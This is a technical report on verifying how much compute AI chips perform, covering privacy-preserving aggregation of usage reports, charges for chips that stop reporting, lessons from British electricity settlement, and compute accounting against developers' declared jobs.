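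The authority would at least know that reports were missing, because it receives the number of reports along with the total. If it expects 240,000 reports a day and the count is 237,600, the missing 2,400 could account for up to 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Late reports could go into a separate collection, which the authority would total a week later if enough had arrived. The servers would then have to check that no late report was already in the original batch, since DAP's replay check only works within one collection.

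The chip's clock also affects whether its reports are counted. Servers normally reject reports dated more than a few minutes in the future, although the sender can try again later. They may also delete old report IDs to save space, and must then drop any report too old to check for replay.

### A large batch from a single company

DAP also sets a minimum batch size, and the servers must not release a total until the batch has at least that many reports. However, those reports may all come from the same source. A company's data center with 10,000 chips would meet a minimum of 1,000 reports in its first hour, but the total would then be the company's hourly use, which it wanted to hide.

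Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that servers could check how many distinct clients, or senders of reports, are in a batch. For chips, the number of distinct owners would be a better test. Two owners are too few, because each could subtract its own use from a published total and learn the other's. With three, any two could pool their figures to work out the third's. Even a batch from ten owners reveals a lot about one of them if it has 90 percent of the chips.

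The servers could also add random noise to their sums. Enough noise to hide one chip would make little difference to a country's total, but enough noise to hide a company with 90 percent of the chips would make the total useless for accounting.

Sometimes the authority will need a total for each company, for example to enforce a per-company limit. DAP could still hide how the work was spread over chips and hours. A monthly total would reveal roughly how much the company computed, but not when it started a training run.

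### Cumulative counters and hidden sums

The usage report described in the first section gives a chip's lifetime total, so if one report is lost, the next still includes the work it recorded. Much of this advantage is lost when the individual totals are hidden and only their sum is revealed. Suppose chip A's counter goes from 620 to 623 in a day and chip B's goes from 410 to 412. The sum rises from 1,030 to 1,035, so the chips did 5 units of work. But if B's second report is missing, the new sum is only 623, and the day's work appears to be −407 units.

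Each server could keep its latest share from each chip and subtract it from the next one. This would be better than switching to hourly figures, which would give up the advantage of a lifetime total. Subtraction works on shares just as addition does, so the servers would get shares of the work done between the two reports without learning either counter value. They would include only chips that reported at both the start and the end of the period. DAP would need an extension for this, since it allows the servers to use each report only once.

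### The same chip counted twice

The servers can use report IDs to detect copies of a single message, but a faulty chip might prepare two reports of the same hour's work, each with its own random ID. The shares would not match either, because the chip would split 40 into 73 and 68 the first time and perhaps into 12 and 28 the second. The two reports would look to the servers as if they came from different chips.

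The servers therefore need to know which chip sent each report. DAP allows for this, and Geoghegan and colleagues mention hardware devices with a built-in identity as a suitable case. The chip could put its ID, a sequence number and a signature in a part of the report that both servers can read. The servers would accept only one report for each chip and sequence number, without learning how much work the chip had done.

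A sale or lease creates a harder problem, because two operators may include the same chip in their totals. Suppose a cloud provider reports on 10,000 chips and leases 1,000 of them to a developer. The developer reports on 3,000 chips, including the leased ones. The two totals add up to 13,000 chips, although only 12,000 exist. If each operator has its own DAP collection, the replay check will not detect the overlap, because a chip can send a different valid report to each.

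One solution is to compare the lists of chip IDs across all collections. If the companies object to publishing these lists, they could instead publish a hash of each chip's ID combined with a secret random number, as in the license log. Both operators would have to use the same random number for a given chip, or the hashes would not match.

Once the servers find a shared chip, a registry has to decide which operator counts it. If the chip is sold at noon, the seller would count its work up to noon and the buyer would count it from then on. An hourly report covering 11:30 to 12:30 would have to be split, so it would be simpler for the chip to send an extra report at the handover. For a lease, the registry could assign the work to the developer and leave the provider responsible only for the chip's location. Either rule works if everyone uses the same one.

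### Checking licenses when the readings are hidden

In the earlier licensing example, chip B's surplus of 0.3 cancelled out chip C's deficit in the accountant's total for the site. DAP would hide both errors because it releases only totals.

Before splitting its reading, the chip could compare its use with its license and report whether the two agree, but altered firmware could falsely report that they do. DAP's range proof could make part of this comparison instead. The upper end of the range is the same for every chip in a collection, so chips with the same weekly allowance could form one collection with that allowance as the limit. The servers would then reject any report above the limit, such as chip B's. Chip C's report would pass because it was below the limit.

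Another option is to make the comparison inside trusted hardware, such as a FlexHEG guarantee processor. The processor could receive encrypted readings from other chips, check each against its license and release only the total and the number of mismatches. Nobody has built such hardware yet. Petrie and colleagues propose it partly because a third party that all the major powers would trust is so hard to find.

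Secret shares could also support a check on each chip if the servers were willing to go beyond DAP's rules. This is an illustration, with chip C's figures in tenths, so that 3.0 issued becomes 30:

| Chip C | Value | Leader's share | Helper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 21 | 50 | 72 |
| Forfeited | 0 | 33 | 68 |
| Unspent | 6 | 90 | 17 |
| Minus issued | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 98 (= −3) | 42 | 56 |

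The allowance issued is already in the license log, so the Leader can subtract it openly. The two servers then reveal 42 and 56, which add up to 98, or −3. The authority learns that chip C is 0.3 short but not how much it used. If the chip's figures balanced, the sum would be 0 and the authority would learn nothing else. DAP forbids this check because it amounts to a batch of one chip. A chip could also pass the check by inventing figures that balance.

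### Keeping the records and opening a sample

A company could also keep its readings and give the verifier only signed hashes of them. The verifier would later choose some of the hashes, ask for the readings behind them, and check that they match. The chips can sign the hashes. If the verifier doesn't trust the chips, small monitoring devices on the data center's network cables can hash the traffic instead.

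As in the license log, each record must include a random number before it is hashed. The verifier must choose the sample after receiving the hashes, so that the company cannot prepare only those records. It must also treat a lost record as a failed check, because otherwise the company could hide inconvenient records by claiming to have lost them.

Auditors could open the selected records on isolated machines inside the data center, and only an agreed result, such as "matches its license", would leave. If the company and the auditors do not trust each other's computers, each can run the check on its own machine, and the result leaves only if the two outputs match. A mismatch could come from a hardware fault, so they should agree in advance on how to investigate one.

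The number of checks depends mainly on the smallest amount of cheating the verifier wants to catch. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips send false reports all day, 2,400 of its 240,000 hourly records are false, and a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one chip does so, the same sample has a 3 percent chance, and raising that to 95 percent takes about 28,000 records. But one chip is a ten-thousandth of the site's capacity. Hiding an important training run would require false reports from many more chips, which a sample is much more likely to catch.

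An auditor who samples a false record may not recognise it as false. If somebody has slowed the chip's meter, the record will still match its hash, so the auditor has to compare it with other evidence, such as the license or the operator's job logs. The auditor can do this because they see the individual reading, which DAP would have hidden. If the company publishes a Merkle root with subtotals, the verifier also gets a correct total, though that total is no longer secret from the verifier.

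### The surveillance objection

A system that reports on every AI chip could be abused. A government that saw the readings could watch a rival's research, give a favoured company advance notice of a competitor's training run, or single out a university or political group for using more computing than the government liked. Even if the current authority wants only totals, a later one could demand the individual readings.

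| Method | What the authority sees | What secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DAP | Totals of large batches | At least one server stays honest |
| Guarantee processor | The total and the number of mismatches | Nobody breaks the enclosure |
| Hashes and samples | Hashes and the results of selected checks | Nothing else leaks when auditors open records |

DAP best addresses the worry about stored data, because a court order against one server would produce only random numbers. The two servers should be in different countries, though, since a government with power over both could combine the shares. DAP also allows servers to keep only running sums and report IDs, which would leave no old readings to seize. The auditors proposed above need the shares for longer, so the servers should delete them as soon as each audit ends.

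An authority would also have trouble quietly reducing the minimum batch size from 1,000 to 1. Each chip encrypts its shares together with the collection's settings, including that minimum. An honest server with different settings could not decrypt the shares, so the authority would first have to get the chips to accept the new settings.

DAP lets the servers see which chips are reporting, because they need that information to find duplicates. If chips reported only when they were busy, the servers could follow a training run without seeing any readings. For this reason, Geoghegan and colleagues recommend sending reports at regular intervals, so an idle chip should report zero every hour. The servers would still learn how many chips each owner has.

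Hashes keep a company's readings private from its competitors better than from its own government, because the company still has the full readings and a court can order it to hand them over, as it can with other business records. The hashes even help the government, because the company can't alter the readings without being caught.

These methods don't settle whether the authority should collect the totals at all. Mozilla faced this question in 2024, when it tested DAP in Firefox to let advertisers count the people who responded to their adverts without identifying them. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint because Mozilla had turned the test on without asking users.

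## Electricity settlement: closing accounts when readings are late or missing

DAP's servers permanently reject any report that arrives after its batch has closed. An electricity market can't do this, because somebody has to pay for every unit that customers use. Britain's market issues bills based on incomplete readings and corrects them for more than a year. Much of its procedure would suit a record of compute, but its way of filling in missing readings would be unsafe to copy.

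Elexon, which runs the process, settles each half-hour separately. Suppliers buy electricity in advance for the customers they expect to serve. Elexon compares what each supplier bought with what its customers used in that half-hour, and charges or credits the supplier for the difference. It therefore needs a consumption figure for every supplier in all 48 half-hours of the day, but most household meters used to show only a running total that somebody had to read.

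### Estimating a missing reading

A traditional household meter is a cumulative counter, so readings in January and July show how much electricity the household used in those six months, but not when. A data collector working for the supplier converts the difference into a yearly figure, which serves as the forecast until the next reading. A standard profile for that type of customer then spreads the year's use over the half-hours. A household with a forecast of 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year uses an average of 0.15 kilowatt-hours per half-hour, and the profile might assign twice that to a half-hour on a winter evening. When the next reading arrives, the collector replaces the forecast with the household's actual use between the two dates, but the profile still determines how much of it falls in each half-hour.

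Britain is now replacing these profiles with real half-hourly readings under Market-wide Half-Hourly Settlement (MHHS). The new systems went live on 22 September 2025, and an 18-month period for moving customers to them was approved that October, according to the MHHS Programme's *Milestone Updates*. techUK's *Goverment, NESO, Ofgem publish Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) reports that suppliers had moved more than 11.3 million smart meters by July 2026. Estimates will still be necessary because smart meters can lose their connection and some homes have older meters. Under the reform, these gaps are filled using the pattern of readings from similar customers.

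### Settlement runs and closing dates

Elexon calculates the charges for each day in an initial settlement and four later ones, as set out in *Section U* of the market's rulebook. Each later run adds the readings that have arrived since the previous one, and suppliers pay or receive only the difference. *Settlement Timetable* (Priestley, 2014) lists how much of the energy had to be based on actual readings by each run. For customers without half-hourly meters, the required share rose from 30 percent to 97 percent over about a year of runs.

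| Run | Existing timetable | Planned timetable | Real readings required (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First financial run | 15 working days | 7 working days | none listed |
| First reconciliation | 38 working days | 29 working days | 30% |
| Second reconciliation | about 4 months | replaced by the final run | 60% |
| Third reconciliation | about 7 months | none | 80% |
| Final reconciliation | 14 months | 4 months | 97% |
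| Post-final run, if needed | 28 months | 20 months | none listed |

The planned dates come from two MHHS Programme documents, *Milestone 16 (M16)* and *MHHS Settlement Timetable Consultation on Final Reconciliation Run (RF) Reductions* (2026). The consultation proposed closing accounts after seven months for days from 1 October 2026 and after four months for days from 1 April 2027. Under this plan, accounts for a day in October 2026 would close in May 2027 instead of December 2027. The programme scheduled the first decision for October 2026 and the rest for spring 2027.

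Whether to shorten the timetable depends partly on how much late readings change the result. A group of settlement experts proposed closing at seven months if volumes change by less than 1 percent between the seven-month run and the final one. A similar test applies to the four-month close. The group would average the absolute changes over four quarters, separately for each class of meter, so that a rise in one class cannot offset a fall in another. It found no reason in the 2024 figures to delay, and found that keeping the 14-month close would add little accuracy.

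A disputes committee can change a closed account by ordering a post-final run to correct a serious error, such as one caused by a meter that sent wrong readings on time. Elexon's *Update on investigations into Settlement errors at two GSP groups* describes two meters that installers had connected in reverse, so they recorded energy entering a region as energy leaving it. Elexon could correct one error in the normal runs, but the other dated back further.

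### Sharing out the unexplained difference

These two meters matter so much because Elexon can compare suppliers' figures with a second measurement, the energy entering each of 14 regions. Some of that energy is lost in the wires, so Elexon adds losses on the local networks to customers' readings, using factors forecast in advance. The result rarely matches the regional total exactly, because estimates and loss forecasts are imperfect, some meters are faulty and some people steal electricity.

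Elexon scales suppliers' volumes up or down to match the energy that entered the region, a step called group correction. Suppose 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) enter a region in one half-hour. Supplier A's figures, including losses, come to 600 MWh and supplier B's to 380, which leaves 20 MWh unexplained. If the same correction factor applies to both suppliers, Elexon multiplies each figure by 1,000/980, or about 1.02. It then charges A for 612.2 MWh and B for 387.8.

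Months later, real readings show that A's customers used 620 MWh. The two figures now add up to 1,000 MWh, so no correction is needed and B gets back the 7.8 MWh it was overcharged. Elexon's *Issue 119 Workgroup 1* (2025) confirms that every settlement run recalculates the factor. If A's readings had never arrived, B would have kept paying for part of A's electricity.

The discrepancies are large enough to cause disputes, and the energy regulator Ofgem wrote in its *Energy price cap methodology* (2025) that they had become significant in recent years. The September 2025 reform also changed who pays for them. Drax's *Ofgem to amend half-hourly ‘Group Correction Factors’ from 5 May 2026* (2026) describes one class of customers with half-hourly meters who had previously paid none of the correction. The reform gave their actual readings a weight of 0.55 and their estimates a weight of 0.95. If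 the full correction in a half-hour were 2 percent, an actual reading would rise by 1.1 percent and an estimate by 1.9 percent.

The lower weight gives suppliers a reason to obtain real readings, but it also made large users with accurate meters pay for electricity they had not used. According to Drax, which supplies such customers, Elexon estimated that this cost them about £1.6 million for one month. Drax asked Ofgem to restore the old weights and backdate the change. Ofgem restored them from 5 May 2026 but refused to backdate them, to avoid applying rules retrospectively (*P507 Balancing and Settlement Code (BSC) proposed changes*, 2026). When Elexon recalculates old days with new readings, it therefore normally uses the rules that applied at the time.

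Estimates can also distort the accounts even when real readings are available. According to Utility Week's *Octopus settlement error costs other suppliers £50m*, Octopus Energy estimated the electricity that about 40,000 customers generated at home between June 2022 and October 2023, although it could have used actual data. The estimates were far higher than those customers could have produced. Other suppliers paid at least £49 million extra through group correction and were due to recover that money through settlement.

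### What carries over to chips

A record of compute could use the same series of settlement runs. The first run would produce a total quickly, using estimates for missing readings, and later runs would replace the estimates with signed readings. Each version would need its own date and signature so that an auditor could see which figures had changed.

If a report from a chip with a cumulative counter is lost, the collector loses information about when the chip was used but not about how much, as with a household meter. Timing matters if a limit applies to a calendar month. Suppose no reports arrive from a chip with a top clock speed of 1.7 GHz for the last seven days of March and the first three of April, and its counter rises by 1.0 × 10¹⁵ cycles over those ten days. The chip can run at most 0.44 × 10¹⁵ cycles in three days, so at least 0.56 × 10¹⁵ ran in March. If the owner cannot produce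 the missing reports, the collector could count the full 1.0 × 10¹⁵ towards the March limit.

A compute record should not use group correction. Elexon has to charge someone for all the electricity that enters a region, and spreading a small error over many suppliers is a practical way to do it. But a compute record exists partly to find out who did the unexplained work. If the collector split 20 units of missing compute among five developers, four of them might be assigned part of the fifth's secret training run, and the accounts would balance whether or not the reports were complete. The collector should record the difference on a separate line, however small it is. The next section covers how large the difference has to be before it matters.

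### Charging a silent chip

Estimates based on average use work for households because their missing readings are mostly accidental. A developer, however, could deliberately stop a chip's reports just before a period of heavy use. Suppose the chips at a site normally run half the time. If a 1.7 GHz chip sent no reports for ten days, an estimate based on that average would record about 0.73 × 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip ran without a break, it would do 1.47 × 10¹⁵, and half its work would be missing from the record. A later report would correct the estimate, but the developer could prevent that by never letting the chip report again.

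A safer rule, offered here as an illustration, would charge the chip for the most work it could have done:

charge = the smaller of (maximum rate × time since the last report) and (unspent allowance)

Suppose the chip has an unspent allowance of 1.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles, with 0.9 × 10¹⁵ on its meter and one unused license for 1.0 × 10¹⁵. In ten days (864,000 seconds) at 1.7 billion cycles a second, the chip could have run about 1.47 × 10¹⁵ cycles. This is less than the unspent allowance, so the collector charges 1.47 × 10¹⁵ cycles. After about 13 days of silence, the charge reaches 1.9 × 10¹⁵ and stops rising unless the authority issues the chip another license.

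When the chip reports again, the collector replaces the charge with the true figure. If the counter has risen by only 0.6 × 10¹⁵, the collector credits the owner with the excess 0.87 × 10¹⁵. Owners therefore can't gain by withholding reports, and an honest owner whose report is late loses nothing permanently.

The rule depends on several inputs that an owner might try to influence:

- The maximum rate has to be the highest speed at which the chip can run, because an owner might push the clock above its advertised speed.
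- The collector has to measure elapsed time with its own clock. It also has to guard against old reports, since an owner could hold one for a week and present it as new. If each report includes a random number that the collector recently issued, the silence can count from the moment of issue.
- The allowance limits the charge only if the licensing mechanism works. If an inspector finds signs of tampering, the collector should drop that limit and charge for the whole period at the maximum rate.

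A missing reading should be estimated against the interest of whoever failed to report it. Entering the maximum for a chip that doesn't report is therefore safe only when a high figure is bad for the owner. If a treaty gave each country a future quota in proportion to its past use, owners would benefit from not reporting, because the maximum would inflate their totals. The collector would have to enter zero instead. Octopus's estimates had a similar problem, since overstating customers' generation raised other suppliers' bills.

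### When to close the accounts

The range this method gives narrows over successive runs. The figures below are invented and cover one day at a site with 10,000 chips, in units of 10¹⁵ cycles.

| Time since the day in question | Chips with no report | Reported use | Charge for silent chips | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 | 1,200.0 | 14.7 | 1,214.7 |
| 30 days | 5 | 1,209.0 | 0.7 | 1,209.7 |
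| 4 months | 2 | 1,209.3 | 0.3 | 1,209.6 |

The collector should publish both the reported use and the highest possible total, because a single figure would not show how much of it is estimated.

Even the two-day figure would pass the MHHS Programme's 1 percent test for closing accounts, because later reports raise it by only 0.8 percent. But 1 percent of a large fleet's work could be a training run that somebody wanted to hide, so a compute record might need a stricter test, applied to each owner separately. Its operators could start with a long correction period, measure how much late reports change the totals, and then shorten the period as Britain is doing.

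At the closing date, the charges for chips that still hadn't reported would become final. This deadline would encourage owners to find missing reports, but if the final charges were based on averages, some owners would benefit from losing theirs. If someone later discovers a faulty meter or a forged report, the collector should still be able to correct the record, but should do so by publishing a signed amendment and leaving the original total in place.

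The record also needs a grace period, after which the collector asks the owner for an explanation. A day or two would allow for most network faults at a connected data center that reports hourly. The provisional charge would start immediately, so a long grace period would not let anyone hide work.

### Network faults, air gaps and stored chips

A network fault usually affects many chips at once. Reports stop arriving from a whole rack or building, and the stored reports arrive together when the connection returns. The collector can check them against the gaps in the numbering. If reports stop arriving from only a few chips while their neighbours on the same network keep reporting, a network fault is less likely to be the cause.

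An air-gapped site has no outside network connection, often for security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that randomly timed queries that require a fast answer may not work there. But the owner already has to bring in license files another way, and the chips' signed reports could leave the same way. With a weekly exchange, the collector would expect no reports between visits and would count the chips as silent only once a delivery was missed. The random number for the next report could be brought in with the licenses.

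Chips in storage have a legitimate reason for not reporting, but the illustrative rule would still add a charge for each one. The owner could avoid this by using up a chip's allowance before switching it off. If the last signed report shows an empty meter and the authority's ledger shows no unused licenses, the chip has no allowance left, so the charge is zero even after a year without reports. When the chip returns to service, its counter should match the last report. An idle chip that is still switched on can keep reporting its total, which will stay the same or, if the counter records clock cycles, rise slowly.

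Inspectors could also look for stored chips in person. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest checking the serial numbers of a random sample, but warn that labels alone are not enough. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already in China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the equipment works. For a stored chip, the test could include a fresh signed report, which a replica without the device key could not produce.

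### Dead chips

A dead chip cannot pass that test, so it is harder to distinguish from a replica. The dead chip's counter may also be unreadable, in which case nobody can determine how much work the chip did after its last report.

Operators rarely publish how many GPUs fail permanently, but the interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run, mentioned earlier, allow a rough upper limit. If each interruption had destroyed a GPU, about 3 percent would have failed in 54 days, or 20 percent a year. The real rate must have been much lower, because software and network faults also stop training runs and many GPUs work again after a restart.

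Suppose 2 percent of a site's 10,000 chips fail each year. With hourly reports, each of these 200 chips loses at most an hour of its record. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the unrecorded total is at most 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The loss can be equally small at an air-gapped site if another machine saves the reports every hour, because the last report then remains available after the chip fails.

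A bigger risk is that an owner falsely reports working chips as dead. Suppose the 200 chips still work and each has 13 days of allowance left. Together they could do about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP before their licenses ran out, or 2 percent of the threshold. If the owner had also broken the licensing mechanism, the same chips could do up to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, well over half the threshold. The illustrative charge covers all the compute in the first case, but in the second it covers only the allowance and misses whatever the chips do after that.

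The collector should therefore keep the charge in place until the owner hands over the chip or an inspector confirms that it is beyond repair. The manufacturer might still be able to identify a broken chip from its fuses. Avellar and Grunewald also list random return requests, in which an authority asks an owner to send back selected chips at short notice. They rate these as highly effective, though export controls do not yet include them. An owner who had sold a chip and reported it dead would have trouble returning it.

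If the chip's identity and failure are confirmed, the collector can limit the charge to the time before the failure. If nobody can establish when the chip failed, the full charge should stand. An owner with an unusually high number of failed chips would deserve a closer look even if each case seemed plausible.

### Withheld reports

A developer may also let a chip report normally but withhold selected messages. This achieves little if usage reports are cumulative, because the next report includes the missing work. Withholding is more serious for workload certificates, Baker and colleagues' term for signed records of what a group of chips did in a particular job. Each certificate covers only one job, so deleting it could remove all evidence of a prohibited training run. They propose several ways to expose such deletions, all requiring system software that the owner cannot alter.

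A chip could keep a permanent count of its certificates in fuses or other storage that only allows increases. If it has produced 212 and the verifier has received 211, the owner must supply the missing one. The verifier sends a random number with each request for the count, and the chip signs that number together with the count, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The count should include certificates still in progress, as Baker and colleagues suggest, or an unfinished job could go unnoticed.

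Alternatively, the chip could hold the certificates in ordinary memory and stay switched on until the verifier collects them. Cutting the power would erase them, so the verifier needs evidence that the chip has stayed on. The verifier could send the chip an encrypted password at start-up and ask for it back later, since a chip that has lost power no longer has the password. Or the chip could record in memory how long it has been running. Both methods need less permanent storage, but an accidental power cut destroys the same evidence as a deliberate one, and the verifier can't tell them apart. A stored count would at least show how many certificates had disappeared.

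A count is useless if the chip never reports again. For this case, Baker and colleagues propose that chips share their certificates periodically and lose some functions if no acknowledgement arrives in time. The same condition could apply to usage reports. The collector would sign a receipt for the latest report, and the chip would slow down or stop if it went, say, ten days without a valid receipt. An air-gapped site could bring in receipts along with its licenses. The chip would need to measure the ten days reliably, for example by counting its own clock cycles.

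Under this rule, an owner whose chip fails to report loses the use of the chip and also takes a charge in the accounts. But an honest site's chips could also stop if the collector's systems failed or the collector refused to sign receipts. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. For receipts, this could mean letting any one of several independent collectors acknowledge a report, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. One dishonest collector could then keep a chip running without reports, so each receipt should be public and include the report's hash. The other collectors could then ask to see the report and check it against the hash.

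## Compute accounting: comparing reported use with the capacity of the chips

A developer who withholds the certificate for a prohibited job still has to explain what its chips were doing while the job ran. If a site has 10,000 chips and the declared jobs for March occupied only 7,000 of them, the auditor will ask about the other 3,000. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, a verifier establishes how much computing the known chips did and how much of it the declared jobs account for. If they account for nearly all of it, too little is left for a large hidden training run.

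Earlier writers used the term "compute accounting" more narrowly, to mean estimating how much compute a customer had consumed on a particular cluster, or group of linked chips. A cloud provider could make that estimate without checking what the rest of its chips were doing. Baker and colleagues need figures for both the compute supplied and the compute explained, because the difference between them is what matters.

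The license accounts described earlier compare a chip's use with its allowance, but not with the jobs it ran, so a chip that stayed within its allowance could have used all of it on a secret model.

The argument works only if the register lists every chip, the total for those chips is right, and the declared jobs took place and needed as much computing as the developer claims. If any of these conditions fails, the accounts can appear to balance despite a hidden run.

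### Estimating chip-hours from declared jobs

The simplest version, which Baker and colleagues call Option A, does not need a trusted counter in the chip. The verifier counts the hours for which the chips were active, and then calculates how many of those hours the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues use a measure called model FLOP utilization, which counts each operation the model requires once, even if the chip performs it twice. Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Large training runs commonly reach around 50 percent.

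Suppose a developer truthfully declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the imaginary chips used earlier, which have a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. If the true utilization is 40 percent, the run takes about 347 million chip-hours. A cautious verifier who assumes 50 percent will credit the developer with only 278 million. That leaves 69 million chip-hours unexplained even though the declaration is true, enough for another run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilization.

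The verifier has good reason to assume high utilization, because too low a figure lets a dishonest developer hide work. If the verifier assumed 40 percent and the developer secretly achieved 50, the run would take 278 million chip-hours, but the formula would allow 347 million. The developer could use the spare 69 million for a hidden run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the accounts would still balance. However, assuming too high a figure creates false alarms.

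A better estimate would reduce both problems. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at the utilization that similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters, or modelling the hardware's best possible performance. The verifier could also help an honest but inefficient developer reach the assumed utilization. This would save the developer money, but between rival states it would also transfer technology.

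The verifier also needs to check the peak speed, because a chip maker might collude with a developer from its own country. If the maker understated the peak by 10 percent, the formula would overcount chip-hours by about 11 percent. The verifier could compare the chip with a known one or, for more precision, take a sample apart layer by layer and scan it.

### What signed counters improve

With a reliable signed counter in every chip, the verifier would not need to guess the utilization. It could keep the accounts in FLOP:

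remainder = operations the chips counted − operations the declared jobs explain

If we ignore repeated operations for now, the counters in the example would rise by 5 × 10²⁶ whether the chips ran at 40 or 50 percent utilization. The honest developer's shortfall would disappear, and a dishonest developer could not hide extra work by running the chips more efficiently than the verifier expected, because the counters would include that work.

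A counter records every operation the chip performs, but a declared total is usually calculated from the size of the model and the amount of data, which determine how many operations the training requires. The chips may perform considerably more operations than that, so the two totals may not match.

During training, a chip passes data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so chips often discard some and recalculate them when needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of substantial recomputation. Both figures are correct, but the accounts show an unexplained gap of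 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the same ratio, a declared run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would leave 2.5 × 10²⁶ unexplained, which is more than the gap that came from guessing the utilization. The verifier has to allow for recomputation:

operations explained = declared operations × allowed ratio

Baker and colleagues use this formula in their Option B, where the verifier has no trusted counter and estimates the chips' total from physical measurements. The most cautious ratio is 1, which allows no recomputation, so honest developers would have to stop recomputing and their runs would be substantially less efficient. A ratio of 1.5 would let them recompute, but a developer who needed only 1.2 could hide work equal to 30 percent of every declared run.

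Measuring the ratio for each job would be better. The verifier could re-run a small part of the job on its own machines, compare the operations performed with the operations required, and apply that ratio to the whole job. Recomputation is mainly a problem for training, since chips that only answer users' questions do not normally do it.

### Padding, duplicates and cheap answers

Re-running also tests whether a declared job took place. A developer saves many checkpoints, or snapshots of the partly trained model, during a run. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is roughly the same. For a model in use, the verifier can repeat a random sample of questions and compare the answers with the originals.

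The code and the model are trade secrets, so this would happen in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be hard to build because both sides must believe it is secure.

A developer can pass this test and still exaggerate how much computing a job needed. One way is to pad the declared code with calculations that don't affect the result. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the developer pads the code to 5 × 10²⁶. In the real run, the chips skip the padding and use the other 10²⁶ FLOP on a secret model. The counters show 5 × 10²⁶, as declared. When the verifier re-runs a segment with the padded code, it gets the right checkpoint because the padding doesn't change the result.

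Signed counters do not help here, because their total is correct and the false figure is in the declaration. A verifier could have an AI model inspect the code, or use a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, to look for calculations whose results are never used. It could also use scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute used to train it. If a model performs worse than these laws predict for its declared compute, it may have been trained with less. But the laws are imprecise, and if a fifth of the declared compute were padding, the difference in performance might be too small to notice. Baker and colleagues think padding is the hardest to counter of the three kinds of exaggeration they discuss. FlexHEG receipts would count operations as the chips performed them, so they would not include padding that never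 ran.

The developer could also declare the same job twice after running it once. The verifier can search for duplicates and limit how many it accepts, but the limit cannot be zero because researchers have legitimate reasons to repeat nearly identical experiments.

Finally, a developer might exaggerate the compute used to run a model by claiming that a large model answered millions of questions when a method that uses less compute had predicted most of the answers. Checking that the answers match the large model's would not reveal this. Baker and colleagues would also require the developer to supply the large model's intermediate results, which are harder to produce without running it.

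Some jobs on AI chips are not AI work, and the verifier needs a way to check them too. Otherwise, a developer could hide work by reporting it as a type of job that nobody knew how to test. For a physics simulation, the verifier can re-run the steps between two saved states, much as it does for training. Baker and colleagues also recommend asking whether a claim makes commercial sense. If a large AI company reports using a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations, for example, the verifier should question the report.

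### Compute that needs no explanation

The verifier does not have to explain every operation if it can show that some chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can still carry text, so a model running in a pod can answer users' questions. But chips training a model together must constantly exchange large sets of corrections to it, and the slow links would make this impractical between pods.

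Recomputation and padding do not matter for these chips, because the verifier only needs to know that the links are slow. A single pod could still train a model, but 128 of the imaginary chips at 40 percent utilization would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

The restriction could probably work with existing network equipment, inspections and cameras, without access to the developer's code. It would interfere with some legitimate uses, such as generating video, which involves much more data than text does. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, so a limit that is strict enough today may not be in a few years.

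### How small the remainder has to be

At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 of the imaginary chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If the declared jobs account for 98 percent of that, the remaining 2 percent is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.5 times the EU's threshold for a single model.

| Chips | Work in a year at 40% utilization | Share that equals 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9% |
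| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.79% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.079% |

The limit on unaccounted-for compute is therefore an absolute amount, so the tolerable percentage has to shrink as the fleet grows. That amount may also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

Option A cannot come close to this precision for a large fleet. With 100,000 chips, the verifier would need to know utilization to within about a third of a percentage point, enough to distinguish 40.0 percent from 40.3 percent. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day alone. Baker and colleagues mention this variation when discussing how temperature affects chips.

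Baker and colleagues aim only to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the low end of that range, 3,000 of the imaginary chips running for three months would do just under 10²⁵ FLOP. They say methods based on outside measurements are most suitable where it is acceptable for a fairly small share of compute to go undeclared. They also say governments might set the oversight threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips. For a fleet of a million chips, a hidden run at the EU threshold would be well within the likely error.

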